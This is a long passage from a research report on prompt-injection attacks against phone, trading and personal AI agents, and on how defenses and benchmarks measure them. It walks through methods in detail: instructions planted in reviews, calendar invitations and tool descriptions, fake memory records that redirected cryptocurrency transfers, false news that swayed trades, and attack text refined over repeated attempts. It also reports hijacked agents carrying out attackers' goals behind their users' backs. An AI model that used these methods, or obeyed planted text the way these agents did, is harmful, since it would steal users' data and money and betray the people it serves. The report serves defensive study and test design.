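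The study gives clear evidence against one possible defense, looking for text that seems out of place. Realistic lures worked just as often as crude ones. When the researchers asked a model to spot altered screenshots, it flagged 59% of them but also 36% of the untouched ones, so a filter like that would interrupt more than a third of normal screens. A real planted review would be even harder to spot by its looks, because the app would display it in the same typeface as every other review.

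### Agents that never reach the planted text

Suppose a tester hides an instruction in the reviews of a phone charger and asks two agents to buy the charger. The first agent reads the reviews and obeys the instruction, while the second buys from the search results without opening the reviews. A simple count of hijacked agents would record the second as safe, although it may be just as easy to hijack.

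To measure this problem, Jin and colleagues had a security expert carry out each task by hand and choose one fixed place for the planted text. They then ran three agents: Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro paired with a small model that locates buttons, and GUI-Owl, a small open model that can run on a phone. The two Gemini agents missed the planted text in 13.3% and 12.0% of cases, and GUI-Owl missed it in 22.9%. GUI-Owl is the weakest navigator of the three, so a test with fixed places would make it look safer because it reaches the planted text less often.

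The researchers instead let each agent do the task once without an attack and record its route. Their software then finds the pages on that route where an outsider's text could plausibly appear, picks one where the agent is about to make an important choice, and plants the text there. With this method, the agents missed the text in only 3.6% to 6.0% of cases. Some misses remain because an agent doesn't always take the same route twice.

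Where the text is placed can change the measured attack success rate. Suppose Gemini and GUI-Owl would each obey half of the planted instructions they saw. With text in fixed places, the measured rate would be 43% for Gemini and 39% for GUI-Owl, so GUI-Owl would look safer. With text placed along each agent's route, the rates would be 48% and 47%.

The paper does not make this before-and-after comparison for actual success rates, because it compares different attacks only in the same places, chosen from each agent's route. Those comparisons do show how much the wording matters when the place stays the same. Against Gemini, texts adapted from older benchmarks succeeded in 6.8% of cases, while those that Jin and colleagues developed for each case succeeded in 85.1%. A benchmark that reuses stock phrases can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is, even if the agent reads every phrase.

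The 85% is the chance that an attacker who can practice on the agent eventually finds a text that works. The chance that any one planted review hijacks any one customer is lower. The researchers' system could try up to 15 times per case. After each failure, one model assessed how far the agent had gone along with the text, and another used that assessment to rewrite it. Against Gemini, the search took about eight tries on average. Without the rewriting, the attacks on Gemini succeeded in 28.5% of cases.

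A criminal with the same agent could practice in the same way on his own phone. He would still have to guess what his victims would ask for and which pages their agents would open, and an update to the model could stop his attack from working. The 83 cases also include 39 in which the victim uses an unofficial copy of an app, and the attack counts as a success if the agent just presses "Accept" in a fake dialog box. Attacks that used text in ordinary content succeeded 78% to 82% of the time. Some attacks aimed to make the user's task fail, and those in ordinary text were judged mainly by whether it did. Gemini failed about 45% of the tasks with no attacker present, so ordinary failures may have inflated that part of the count.

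Chen and colleagues exclude runs in which the agent did not reach the planted text. MAI-UI-8B, one of their screen-operating models, missed it in 53 of 142 tasks. It was hijacked in 36 runs, which is 40% of the remaining runs but only 25% of all runs. For Gemini 3 Pro, which missed the text 12 times, the two figures are 67% and 61%. Excluding the misses better shows how each model treats text that it sees, but it also means the models are compared on different sets of tasks, and the weaker navigators probably get easier ones. A buyer choosing between two agents would want both figures.

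Jin and colleagues also checked whether a hijacked agent still did what its user had asked. They looked at attacks meant to steal or change something, on tasks the agent could complete when not under attack. After a successful attack, the Gemini agents still finished the user's task about two-thirds of the time. A user who asked for groceries, and got them, would have little reason to suspect that the agent had also forwarded an email. Checking only the result would miss many of these attacks.

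### A malicious app on the same phone

Zhang and colleagues studied attacks from an ordinary-looking app that the victim has installed, and found agents even easier to attack this way. The app does not have full control of the phone and cannot change the agent's software. The five frameworks they studied run on a computer and control the phone through Android's debugging connection, which is intended for developers.

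One class of weakness arises because a screenshot can contain text that a person looking at the phone would miss, either because it is too faint to notice or because it is in a part of the image that the physical display does not show. The Hacker News, a security news site that examined the study and the frameworks' code, reports that all six vision models tested read text below the usual threshold of human sight in at least 18 of 20 trials. A model that reads a hidden instruction will not necessarily follow it, but if it did, a user watching the screen would have no chance to intervene.

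The other class lies in the connections between the phone, the agent and the computer. Android offers these agents no dedicated channel, so they use channels meant for debugging and accessibility, some of which do not verify who is sending or listening. Another app can exploit this to alter what the agent sees, read what it types or, in some frameworks, run commands on the user's computer. In a further test, an app put a fake login page over the real one, and the agents typed in the user's credentials in all 100 trials.

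These results are alarming for users of the five frameworks, but the attacks need a malicious app, a running agent and, in the tested setups, a debugging connection that most phone owners never turn on. Zhang told The Hacker News that his team had no evidence of anyone using the techniques outside a controlled setting. The team had written privately to the maintainers and received no reply. In mid-July, The Hacker News found several of the flaws still in the code.

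Much of the second class consists of ordinary security flaws that conventional engineering can fix. Two of the frameworks already avoid one flaw each by handling screenshots or commands more carefully, without involving the model. Text that only the agent can see is a harder problem because the agent needs screenshots to operate the phone. Raising the contrast of the image before the model reads it may help somewhat.

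The Open-AutoGLM framework asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, but the model decides which actions are sensitive. Zhang and colleagues consider this inadequate because planted text can change the model's judgment. Confirmation also does not protect against an app that captures what the agent types, because there is no action for the user to confirm. Until Google explains what triggers Gemini's pauses, it is unclear whether planted text could prevent them too.

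### From research frameworks to Gemini

Zhang and colleagues left out assistants that come with the phone, such as Samsung's Bixby. They also left out iPhones, according to The Hacker News. The best evidence that planted text can hijack a shipped assistant comes from *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), which attacked Google's Gemini through calendar invitations. The attacker sent the victim an invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim asked Gemini about upcoming meetings, Gemini fetched the events and read the title too.

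Different invitations led Gemini to open the video-calling app Zoom, send web requests or give away data. The attacks that launched apps worked only on Android. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes the result of the Zoom attack as video streaming of the victim. The planted text instructed Gemini to wait until the user sent a routine reply, such as a thank-you. A check that runs only while the assistant is reading the calendar would therefore miss the resulting action. The attack could fail because Gemini first had to retrieve the right event.

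The attacker needed only a way to send an invitation. Gemini read the invitation's title through its calendar connection, not from a screen, so direct connections can be attacked too. But the attack dates from August 2025. Google released the version of Gemini that operates other companies' apps in February 2026, with the confirmations and handovers already described. The calendar attacks show that a finished product can have this weakness, but they don't show how well today's safeguards work.

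The 2026 studies have the opposite limitation. Two of them tested recent Gemini models, but in research software rather than Google's product. The research agents had no list of permitted apps and were not required to hand payments back to the user. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents with mandatory confirmation or strict limits on tools may behave differently.

Two simpler defenses made attacks on Qwen3.5 less successful, but more than a third still worked. Telling the model to distrust the content of apps cut successful attacks from 51.6% to 37.0%. It also raised the number of runs in which the agent resisted the attack but failed to do the user's task, from 2 to 20. A stronger version added a scanner for planted instructions and a check before each risky action, but lowered the rate only to 35.7%. The scanner was good at catching blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions, but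 many of the planted texts read like normal content. A product that relied on these defenses alone would still be easy to hijack. Google's handover at the payment step could stop a fraudulent purchase even after the model had been misled.

The models in these tests were so easy to influence that planted text can probably influence Gemini while it shops. Whether it can get Gemini to spend money or give away private data without the user's agreement is still unknown, and no experiment on a research framework can settle that.

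### A test that would settle it

An independent laboratory could answer this question with retail phones, the current version of Gemini, Google's default settings and test accounts in the apps that Gemini supports. With the app companies' consent, the testers would plant text only where outsiders can put it, such as a seller's product description, a customer review, a message from a driver or a calendar invitation. The attacks would aim at outcomes that matter to customers, such as swapping an item in the basket, changing the delivery address, sending a made-up secret to an account that the testers control, or placing an order before the user takes over.

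The testers would first rework the text against the product for a fixed number of attempts, as Jin and colleagues did. They would then stop changing it and measure how often it succeeds in fresh runs. This would distinguish what an attacker can eventually achieve with practice from what happens to one customer. They would also run each task without planted text to measure how often Gemini makes the same mistake anyway. To check whether the text reached the agent, they would record its screen and log what its direct connections returned.

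Five runs per attack would be far too few. If an attack worked 1% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 300 runs in which Gemini saw the text. A 1% success rate would mean thousands of bad orders if hundreds of thousands of customers encountered the same planted text.

The laboratory should publish how often the text changed Gemini's behavior, how often Gemini then failed to stop at a sensitive step, and how often the attack succeeded without the user's approval. If planted text often altered the basket but almost never produced an order that the user had not placed, Google's handover would be working, and the remaining danger would be a customer who pays without checking the basket. If unapproved orders or leaks kept occurring, Google would need a block on payments and outgoing data that does not depend on the model. The same test would work for Siri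 or Bixby, and the laboratory would have to repeat it after major updates, because a new model can behave differently with the same safeguards.

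## Whether a trading agent can be made to trade by false news, planted instructions or altered memory

An agent that trades on the news has to let text written by strangers change what it does, whereas a phone agent can buy a charger without obeying anything in the reviews. If a company's auditor resigns, a customer who owns the shares wants her agent to react, preferably before other investors do. A false report of the resignation looks exactly like the news she told the agent to watch for.

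Trading mistakes are also harder to reverse than shopping mistakes. Once a stock order has gone through, the customer can only trade again at the new price. An attacker can also profit without being able to transfer money out of her account. He can buy a stock, publish a false story that makes agents buy it too, and sell at the higher price, or bet on a fall before publishing bad news.

False news moved markets long before language models could trade. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes how hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account in April 2013 and falsely reported explosions at the White House. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost an estimated $136 billion in value.

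### False news and planted instructions compared

Wang and Saxena tested how easily a post like that could change an AI agent's trades. Their agent made each decision with a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model received recent prices, indicators calculated from them, the agent's position and cash, and a news passage. It returned an instruction to buy, sell or hold, a number of shares, and prices at which to close the position.

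The attacker in these tests could only post text in public. The researchers wrote 62 short templates, 25 based on deception techniques and 37 on events that move share prices, such as takeovers and regulatory rulings. They tested the templates on 15 American stocks, in about 10,000 decisions. For comparison, they also planted instructions, such as orders to abandon the trading policy.

| Planted text | Decisions changed |
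|---|---|
| A single false fact, such as an executive's arrest | 79% |
| A made-up panel of price indicators | 65% |
| Several sources that appear to agree | 62% |
| A few selected facts | 53% |
| A vague claim about the market's mood | 51% |
| All false information | 62% |
| All planted instructions | 14% |

The 14% includes attempts to misuse tools, which this agent did not have. Without them, the figure is 16%.

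This gap is strong evidence that an agent can resist crude commands and still be misled by false information. It is weaker evidence that planted instructions pose little danger to traders, because the instructions were generic, and Jin and colleagues' phone attacks worked far better when written for each case. The two groups also overlap, since the texts with selected facts told the agent to decide on those facts alone.

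*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no such gap in a larger system. Instructions hidden in social media posts worked slightly better than fabricated articles, though the difference could be due to chance. A trading agent needs protection against both kinds of attack.

### What the success rate counts

Wang and Saxena first recorded the agent's decision on each stock without any planted text. They then added a template and ran the agent again, ten times in the main test. They define the attack success rate (ASR) as:

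ASR(A, t, μ) = (1/R) × Σ 1[decision in run r ≠ baseline decision]

Here A is the template, t is the stock, μ is the trading mode (aggressive, medium or conservative), and R is the number of runs. The sum covers all R runs. The bracket is 1 if the action or the number of shares differs from the baseline, and 0 otherwise. If the baseline action is to hold Apple and the agent does something else in seven of ten runs, the rate is 70%.

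The rates count any changed decision, even one the attacker did not want, but this loose definition does not explain why they are high. Without planted text, the agent never changed its decision in 150 repeat runs. In the tests based on events, 87% of the changed decisions matched the attacker's intended action. Most of the rest canceled a planned purchase after bad news, and only 9 of 543 went in the opposite direction from the one the attacker intended.

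A more serious problem is that the formula counts every reaction to false news as a failure. An agent that ignored all news would score 0%. An agent that promptly sold on any credible report of fraud could score close to 100%, although its customer might prefer it when there are no hoaxes. The researchers would have to test the agent on matching true reports as well to determine whether it is gullible or just responsive to news. They recommend measuring how often a defense blocks genuine news, but they did not compare the agent's reactions to true and false reports.

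The formula can also miss harm. In one test, the agent already owned the stock and would have sold it even without an attack. None of the attacks changed that decision, so all of them scored 0%. An agent that meant to keep its shares might have sold them under the same attacks, so the result does not show that agents with existing holdings are safe.

### Credibility cues and the agent's position

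Two false news templates of about 30 words changed the trading decision on all 15 stocks in every run. One reported that a chief executive had been arrested, and the other that a finance chief had resigned over inflated revenue. In a smaller test, adding up to 240 other headlines to the feed did not weaken the attack, but those headlines were general market commentary and none contradicted the false claim.

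In some cases, the wording decided whether the false news worked. Removing the named source or the sense of urgency from the arrest report cut its success from 100% to 0%. Hedged wording, such as calling the report unconfirmed, cut success by 60% to 80%. A careful reader would also give less weight to an unsourced rumor, but an attacker can invent a source as easily as the rest of the story. The evidence on wording is thin, since the researchers tried each of five templates on only one stock, with five runs per variation. They also cite a study of AI forecasters in which the claimed publisher made no difference.

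The attacks' success also depended on what the agent already planned to do. A false panel of indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it was about to buy. In the second case, the real indicators already supported the purchase. False facts worked in both situations, changing 69% and 100% of decisions respectively. Average success also varied by stock, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon.

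A story that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions, so an attacker has to write about the stock they are targeting. Setting the agent to trade conservatively cut the attack's average success rate from 70% to 28%, but gave no protection for the two stocks the agent already wanted to buy.

### Larger and newer models

GPT-4o-mini was already old when the study appeared in October 2026. Wang and Saxena argue that cheap, fast models suit retail trading because news loses its value quickly. That is plausible for people who build their own agents, but customers who connect ChatGPT or Claude to a broker may be using a much stronger model.

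The researchers therefore tried five of the strongest attacks on larger OpenAI models, using five stocks. Their average success rate was 65% against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. The false indicators and the sources that appeared to agree never succeeded against GPT-4o, but false facts still changed 93% of its decisions. GPT-4o could compare the indicators with real ones in its prompt, but it could not check claims such as an executive's arrest.

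The two false facts never changed GPT-5's decision on stocks it did not own, but they changed it in 33% to 100% of runs on the three stocks it already owned. A sensible investor who believed the reports might do the same, selling any shares she owned and otherwise not buying. GPT-5's unchanged decisions therefore do not show that it doubted the reports.

The way a test presents planted text can make a model look safer than it is. In most of the study, the researchers put the text at the end of the feed under a label marking it as adversarial. In a separate test with three stocks and twelve strong templates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored all the labeled text. When the same text appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed, it changed 46% of Claude's decisions and 60% to 72% of those made by three other models from OpenAI and Google. Attackers would not label their own posts, so the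 headline rates are closer to what they could expect from their best templates, though not from an average one.

### Agents that check one another

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents, so that one can catch another's mistakes. Wang and Saxena compared three such arrangements with their single agent on eight stocks. Attacks on the single agent succeeded 75% of the time. The rate was 28% when a news analyst passed its findings through a risk evaluator to a trader, and 9% when three analysts reported to an aggregator that combined their views for the trader. When the analysts instead debated before the trader acted, the rate was 74%, apparently because the debate made the false story look like a shared conclusion.

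The aggregator is promising, but the researchers did not test whether it would also make the trader ignore a true report of an arrest. With no attack, the system traded only one of the eight stocks, so the test provides little evidence of how well it acts on good information.

Na and colleagues studied a fuller imitation of a trading firm, with analysts who read the sources, researchers who argue for and against buying, a trader, and a risk manager who makes the final decision. They ran it on GPT-4.1 over 61 trading days in early 2026, for Bitcoin and four large technology-related stocks. Their success rate is stricter than Wang and Saxena's because it covers only days when the undisturbed system would not have made the decision the attacker wanted, and it counts an attack as successful only if it produces that decision.

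| Role attacked | What the attacker changed | Attacks aimed at selling | Attacks aimed at buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | Replaced 10% of the articles | 22% | 19% |
| Social media analyst | Hid instructions in 10% of the posts | 30% | 24% |
| Researcher | Rewrote its standing instructions | 42% | 53% |
| Trader | Rewrote its standing instructions | 18% | 14% |
| Risk manager | Added a false order from a superior | 96% | 99% |

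The table shows the danger of letting the risk manager both enforce the safety rules and make the final decision, because nobody checks it after it has accepted a false order. The table does not rank the roles by how easily an outsider could mislead them, since the last three attacks require access inside the system.

Na and colleagues also compared ways of combining three analysts' reports. When GPT-4.1 agents used a majority vote, attacks meant to make them sell succeeded at most 2% of the time. But 44% of the false-news attacks meant to make them buy succeeded, more than under any other arrangement. On many days one honest analyst already favored buying, so misleading one other analyst was enough to create a majority. The number of agents matters less than whether they have independent reasons to agree. Results differed with Qwen3, a model from Alibaba.

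### Changed decisions and lost money

An attack can change a trading agent's decision without losing the customer any money. For example, the agent might order the sale of a stock it doesn't own, in an account that cannot bet on falling prices. Na and colleagues found many such cases when they calculated the effect of each changed decision on a simulated $100,000 portfolio. Attacks on the risk manager changed 97% of decisions, but the average loss was only $43 per attempt. The typical successful attack caused no loss. False news produced an average gain of $4.

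Customers also gained in some of Wang and Saxena's simulations. Agents with $10,000 of their own money and $10,000 borrowed that saw false good news daily for two months finished an average of $1,309 ahead of agents that saw no false news, mainly because one stock rose sharply. Repeated false bad news left them $309 behind. The agents that bought took larger risks in a market that happened to rise, so their gains don't mean they were safer.

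Sustained attacks can still be expensive. In Na and colleagues' system with majority voting, false news meant to prompt buying cut the quarter's return by about 12 percentage points, to about what holding the assets would have earned.

These simulations use historical prices that do not respond to the agents' orders, so they omit the attacker's most obvious way to profit, which is to sell his own shares to the agents after their buying has pushed up the price. Wang and Saxena estimate that one agent's $16,000 order would lose at most $5 to $20 to such price movement, even in a thinly traded stock. An attacker would therefore need to reach many agents to profit this way. The discussion of account limits covers how that could affect a whole market.

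### Tampering with the agent's records

False news reaches an agent from outside, but in *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) also altered what agents received from their own tools and records. They replayed one October's prices for about 100 stocks and gave each of two agents $5,000. One chose its tools as it went, while the other followed a fixed sequence of steps.

The worst loss came from false information about the agent's holdings. The fixed-sequence agent kept reading that it owned a stock, so it kept selling. The simulation allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and loses money if the price rises. The agent kept adding to its short position in a rising market and lost about 61% of its money.

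The researchers did the reverse to the other agent, making its holding of a stock always appear to be zero, so it kept buying. The stock happened to rise and the agent finished the month up 9.8%, compared with 7.8% without the attack, so a serious loss of control looked like good performance.

In another test, a compromised MCP server falsely showed Microsoft and Apple shares falling by about 60% in a day, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on them. When the displayed prices recovered the next day, the agent sold everything. A day later, it acted as though it still owned the Apple shares.

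These attacks require control of a tool server, stored files or the agent's instructions, so an outsider with only a social media account could not carry them out. A customer whose agent gets prices and holdings directly from the broker is much less exposed. Agents that keep their own record of holdings should compare it with the broker's before every order. That check would have caught the false holdings but not fake news. The smaller changes in return that Yan and colleagues report are harder to interpret, because luck can greatly affect returns over one month of trading.

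### False memories in ElizaOS

An outsider may be able to alter an agent's memory just by talking to it. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. The researchers, from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, first replied to an agent's post on X and simply asked for money, and the agent sent them a small amount of real cryptocurrency.

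Marking text from X as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it stopped this attack. The researchers then got around the defense through the agent's memory, which it shared across users and platforms:

1. The attacker sent the agent a message on Discord, a chat service. The message contained text made to look like a record of earlier conversations, followed by a harmless question.
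2. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message, including the false record.
3. Later, a different user asked the agent on X to transfer cryptocurrency.
4. The agent retrieved its history to help with the request and found the false record, which pointed to the attacker's account.
5. It sent the money there instead of to the recipient the user had named.

The last transfer took place on a test network, so nobody lost money. A filter that checked only the user's request would have found nothing wrong, and the attacker did not have to be present during the transfer.

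Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark of cryptocurrency tasks and tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all now old. The strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost never followed instructions planted in outside data, but attacks using false memories still succeeded about 55% of the time. The researchers put those memories directly into the model's prompt, so the 55% figure doesn't account for attacks that would fail because the agent never stored or retrieved the false memory. Extra training cut the success rate of memory attacks on a smaller model from 85% to 2%, but only on simple tasks similar to those it had trained on.

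The weakness in ElizaOS was partly an ordinary design mistake, since it let one user's messages become trusted history for everyone else. Developers can keep each user's memories separate, record who wrote each entry, and take a payment's recipient only from the current request or a protected address book. A false memory could also cause a bad trade, for instance by recording that the customer had already approved a risky stock.

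### One bad connection can misuse a good one

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in the description that an agent reads before using an MCP tool. The agent may then misuse a different, legitimate tool without running the poisoned one.

Suppose a customer connects her agent to her broker and to a free stock-screening service. The service's description contains a false rule for filling in orders. When she asks the agent to buy an index fund, it calls the broker's genuine order tool but enters a stock the attacker chose. The broker receives a valid order through an approved connection, and nothing in the screening service's own activity looks suspicious.

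*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of attack using the tools of 45 real MCP servers. The researchers added poisoned descriptions and gave 20 model setups ordinary requests. On average, the model called a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose in 36.5% of valid responses. The rate reached 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini, and no model explicitly refused more than 3% of the time. The researchers recorded the models' tool calls, not completed thefts, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

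Attacks written for tool descriptions worked much better than text borrowed from older prompt-injection tests, because they looked like rules for using the tools. The borrowed text almost never worked when placed in tool descriptions.

Connecting only to reputable services reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *MCPSecBench* describes a "rug pull", in which somebody alters a trusted tool in an update, so a check made at installation may no longer apply. *MCPXKIT* (2025) describes malicious tools that copy a legitimate tool's name and are presented as its replacement. In an example from *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), a poisoned description of a tool for looking up medical articles causes an agent to use ordinary file tools to read a personal file and copy out a phone number.

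Skills, packages of written instructions that users download to teach an agent a task, carry a similar risk. An agent is supposed to follow a skill, so it cannot treat all of the skill's instructions as untrusted. The closest evidence comes from MobileRun's saved guides, which were the weakest point in the phone tests. CaMeL does not remove this problem, because its planning model has to treat the tool descriptions it reads as trustworthy, whoever wrote them.

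The agent's software could lock each description or skill to a reviewed version and ask for a new review after any change. It could also keep the broker's connection in a separate session from less trusted tools. This separation would prevent a free screening service from rewriting orders, though its false research could still influence orders if the customer passed it on.

### Checking whether a claim is true

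Separating instructions from data can keep an agent from following commands in an article, but false claims in the article can still mislead it. The agent also needs to know who made a claim and whether an independent source confirms it.

Checking provenance works best for claims that have an official source. An agent could require a company's filing with the American securities regulator before acting on a report that the company's finance chief had resigned. A digital signature on an announcement would show who issued it, but the signer could still be lying. Many true stories start as unofficial reports, so an agent that waited for a filing would miss some of them.

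Corroboration means finding independent support for the claim, so five websites repeating the same post count as one source. Wang and Saxena's agent was easily misled by several sources that appeared to agree, which suggests that counting sources would not be enough. Checking takes time, and the price may move before the agent finishes. For most people investing for years, avoiding a hoax matters more than catching the first few minutes of a rally. The delay would matter more to a customer who wants to trade on breaking news.

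An agent could also limit how much it trades on an unconfirmed claim, for example by changing a holding by no more than 2% until a second source confirms the story. Wang and Saxena propose this, along with checking where a story came from and whether other sources corroborate it, but of their proposed defenses they measured only the aggregator. They rightly want researchers to compare defenses that are set to block the same share of genuine news, because a filter could stop every attack by blocking all news.

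### A test with live broker connections

The existing experiments show that false text can change an agent's decisions, but they don't measure how much a customer with a current model and a real broker connection would lose. Brokers and independent researchers could measure this by testing the agents customers use, including Robinhood's in-app agents and outside agents connected over MCP. They could run the tests in small dedicated accounts with the default settings, then repeat them with approvals turned off.

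Publishing false news about real companies could harm other investors, so the researchers would supply it only to the test agents, through a controlled copy of the web and the research feeds. Each false report would have a true counterpart, such as a real resignation from the past with the names and dates changed. The tests would also include false reports that other sources contradicted, and days with no important news.

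The test should include planted instructions that the researchers have improved over a fixed number of attempts, false memories from earlier conversations, and a poisoned tool connected alongside the broker. It should cover both large companies and small, thinly traded ones, whose share prices are easier to manipulate. Orders for the small companies' shares should go to a market simulator, so that they don't affect real investors and the researchers can estimate an attacker's profit.

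The number of different stocks and stories matters more than the number of repeated runs. Ten runs of one story on one stock are closely related, so Wang and Saxena treat their 15 stocks as the independent cases. Even a result of 15 out of 15 leaves a plausible range of 78% to 100% for the true rate. Testing hundreds of stories would give a much better estimate.

The researchers should report how often an order reached the broker, how often the broker or customer stopped it, and how much money the account lost compared with a run without the attack. If agents reacted equally to true and false reports, the priority would be to check sources better. If they ignored false reports only by ignoring true ones too, they would be safer but of little use for trading on news. If planted instructions or poisoned tools still produced orders that customers had not requested, brokers would have reason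 to require approval for trades by agents that read outside text.

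## Whether training models to resist injection is enough

Many AI developers hope to train models that almost never follow planted instructions. Brokers would then have less reason to make customers approve an agent's trades. This resistance would protect the user in every app the agent opens. Customers would not have to write policies, and agents would keep the usefulness they lose under CaMeL.

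Recent progress gives some support to the hope that training will be enough. In a coding test that Anthropic reported when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, 0.56% of attack attempts succeeded against the new model, down from 7.03% against Opus 4.8. But attackers can try again, so whether a rate is low enough depends on how often they can try and how much one success harms the user.

### How developers build resistance

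The most direct method is to include attacks in training. A developer gives the model a task, such as summarizing an inbox, and hides an instruction in one of the emails. Training then makes the model more likely to finish the summary and ignore the instruction. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many such tasks and is rewarded when it does only what the user wanted. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry group of AI developers, lists this among current practices.

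A model trained on examples of planted instructions learns what they tend to look like, but it may still follow one that looks different. When Patlan and colleagues trained a small model to resist false memories, for instance, the training helped only on simple tasks like those it had practiced. Too much of this training could also make an agent ignore instructions it should follow.

Developers also teach models to rank the sources of instructions. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's request, and text from web pages and tools has little or no authority. If the user asks for a summary and an email says to forward the inbox, a model that follows the ranking writes the summary and does not forward anything. The ranking helps less when the planted text appears to support the user's request, for example by claiming that the shop requires an extra step before checkout.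 It also depends on the agent's software correctly labeling the source of each text.

A detector is a separate model that looks for attacks. Anthropic runs detectors it calls probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the main model acts on it. In some products it adds another classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. A developer can update a detector without retraining the main model, but like the main model, a detector learns from examples, and it misses some attacks and flags some harmless texts. If one text in 1,000 contains an attack and a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, it will raise about ten false alarms for every attack it catches. Making it less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through.

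None of these methods helps against false information that contains no instruction, such as a criminal's account number on a supplier's invoice. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build the models, advises developers not to rely on detection alone and recommends also setting limits outside the agent's reasoning.

### AgentDojo and the problem of fixed tests

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark that was also used to test CaMeL. It pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 629 cases. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the attacker wants it to send him as much money as possible. After each run, software checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

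Attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases, and an attack detector cut the rate to 8%. Attacks rarely worked when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even after accepting it.

That last pattern no longer holds generally. In Anthropic's July tests, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was harder to hijack than the two less capable ones. Claude models now do so well on most public injection benchmarks that Anthropic says it no longer learns much from the scores. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned that a developer can easily build a defense that stops a known set of attacks but fails against new ones, so they designed AgentDojo to let researchers add attacks.

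### What the newest models score

Anthropic now uses a harder benchmark, which the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI developers. Competition participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios that could end in harm such as stolen data or unwanted payments. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have included such safeguards.

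The table also covers two tests in which the attacker could refine its text. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts in each test environment for browser agents.

| Test and model | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt? | Extra safeguards | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Opus 5 | 1 | No | Off | 0.2% |
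| Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Opus 5 | 15 | No | Off | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | No | Possibly on | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | No | Possibly on | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Meta's Muse Spark | 15 | No | Possibly on | 16.5% |
| Coding, Claude Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | Practiced on older models | Off | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, Claude Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | Practiced on older models | Probes on | 4 of 40 scenarios |
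| Browser, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 per environment | Yes | Off | 8.0% of attacks |
| Browser, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 per environment | Yes | On | 1.4% of attacks |

A competitor of OpenAI measured the GPT figures, although any safeguards on OpenAI's public service would have made GPT look better. Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro's score with the others, because competitors had developed some of the attacks on that model.

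Safeguards around the model can matter as much as the model. In the browser test, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against the older Claude Sonnet 4 on its own, but 2.0% succeeded when it had the improved safeguards. That rate is lower than the newer Opus 4.5's rate without them.

Results also vary with how the agent acts. VentureBeat reported in March that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical screen without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic says Opus 5 is much more robust on screens. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. This is an excellent result, but it is still compatible with a failure rate of about 2% in similar scenarios. The Decoder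 also reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

Later releases appear to continue the trend. In September, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released later that month, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the improvement has also reached a cheap model, Claude Haiku 5.5. That matters for trading agents that run on such models.

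### A live test and a mislabeled message

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a complete agent, OpenClaw, which handles its user's files and messages. They ran it on a server with working email and chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They tried each of 169 planted texts or files once with each of five models. The attacker's goals included forwarding private email, turning off the firewall and transferring cryptocurrency.

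The attacks succeeded in 10.7% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% with GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks by email worked in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. All 15 attacks sent through group chats worked on every model, even when the sender was a stranger whom OpenClaw would have blocked from messaging it privately.

OpenClaw's software caused much of this failure. It labeled messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user, while it labeled emails and web pages as tool results. A model that had learned to put the user's instructions above a web page's would therefore give a stranger's message too much authority. Correcting the labels would be a fairly ordinary fix. Of Claude's 18 failures, 15 were in group chats. Without the chats, attacks on Claude would have succeeded about 2% of the time, compared with about 23% for Gemini. The choice of model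 therefore made a large difference, but even the most robust of the five obeyed strangers when the software mislabeled their messages.

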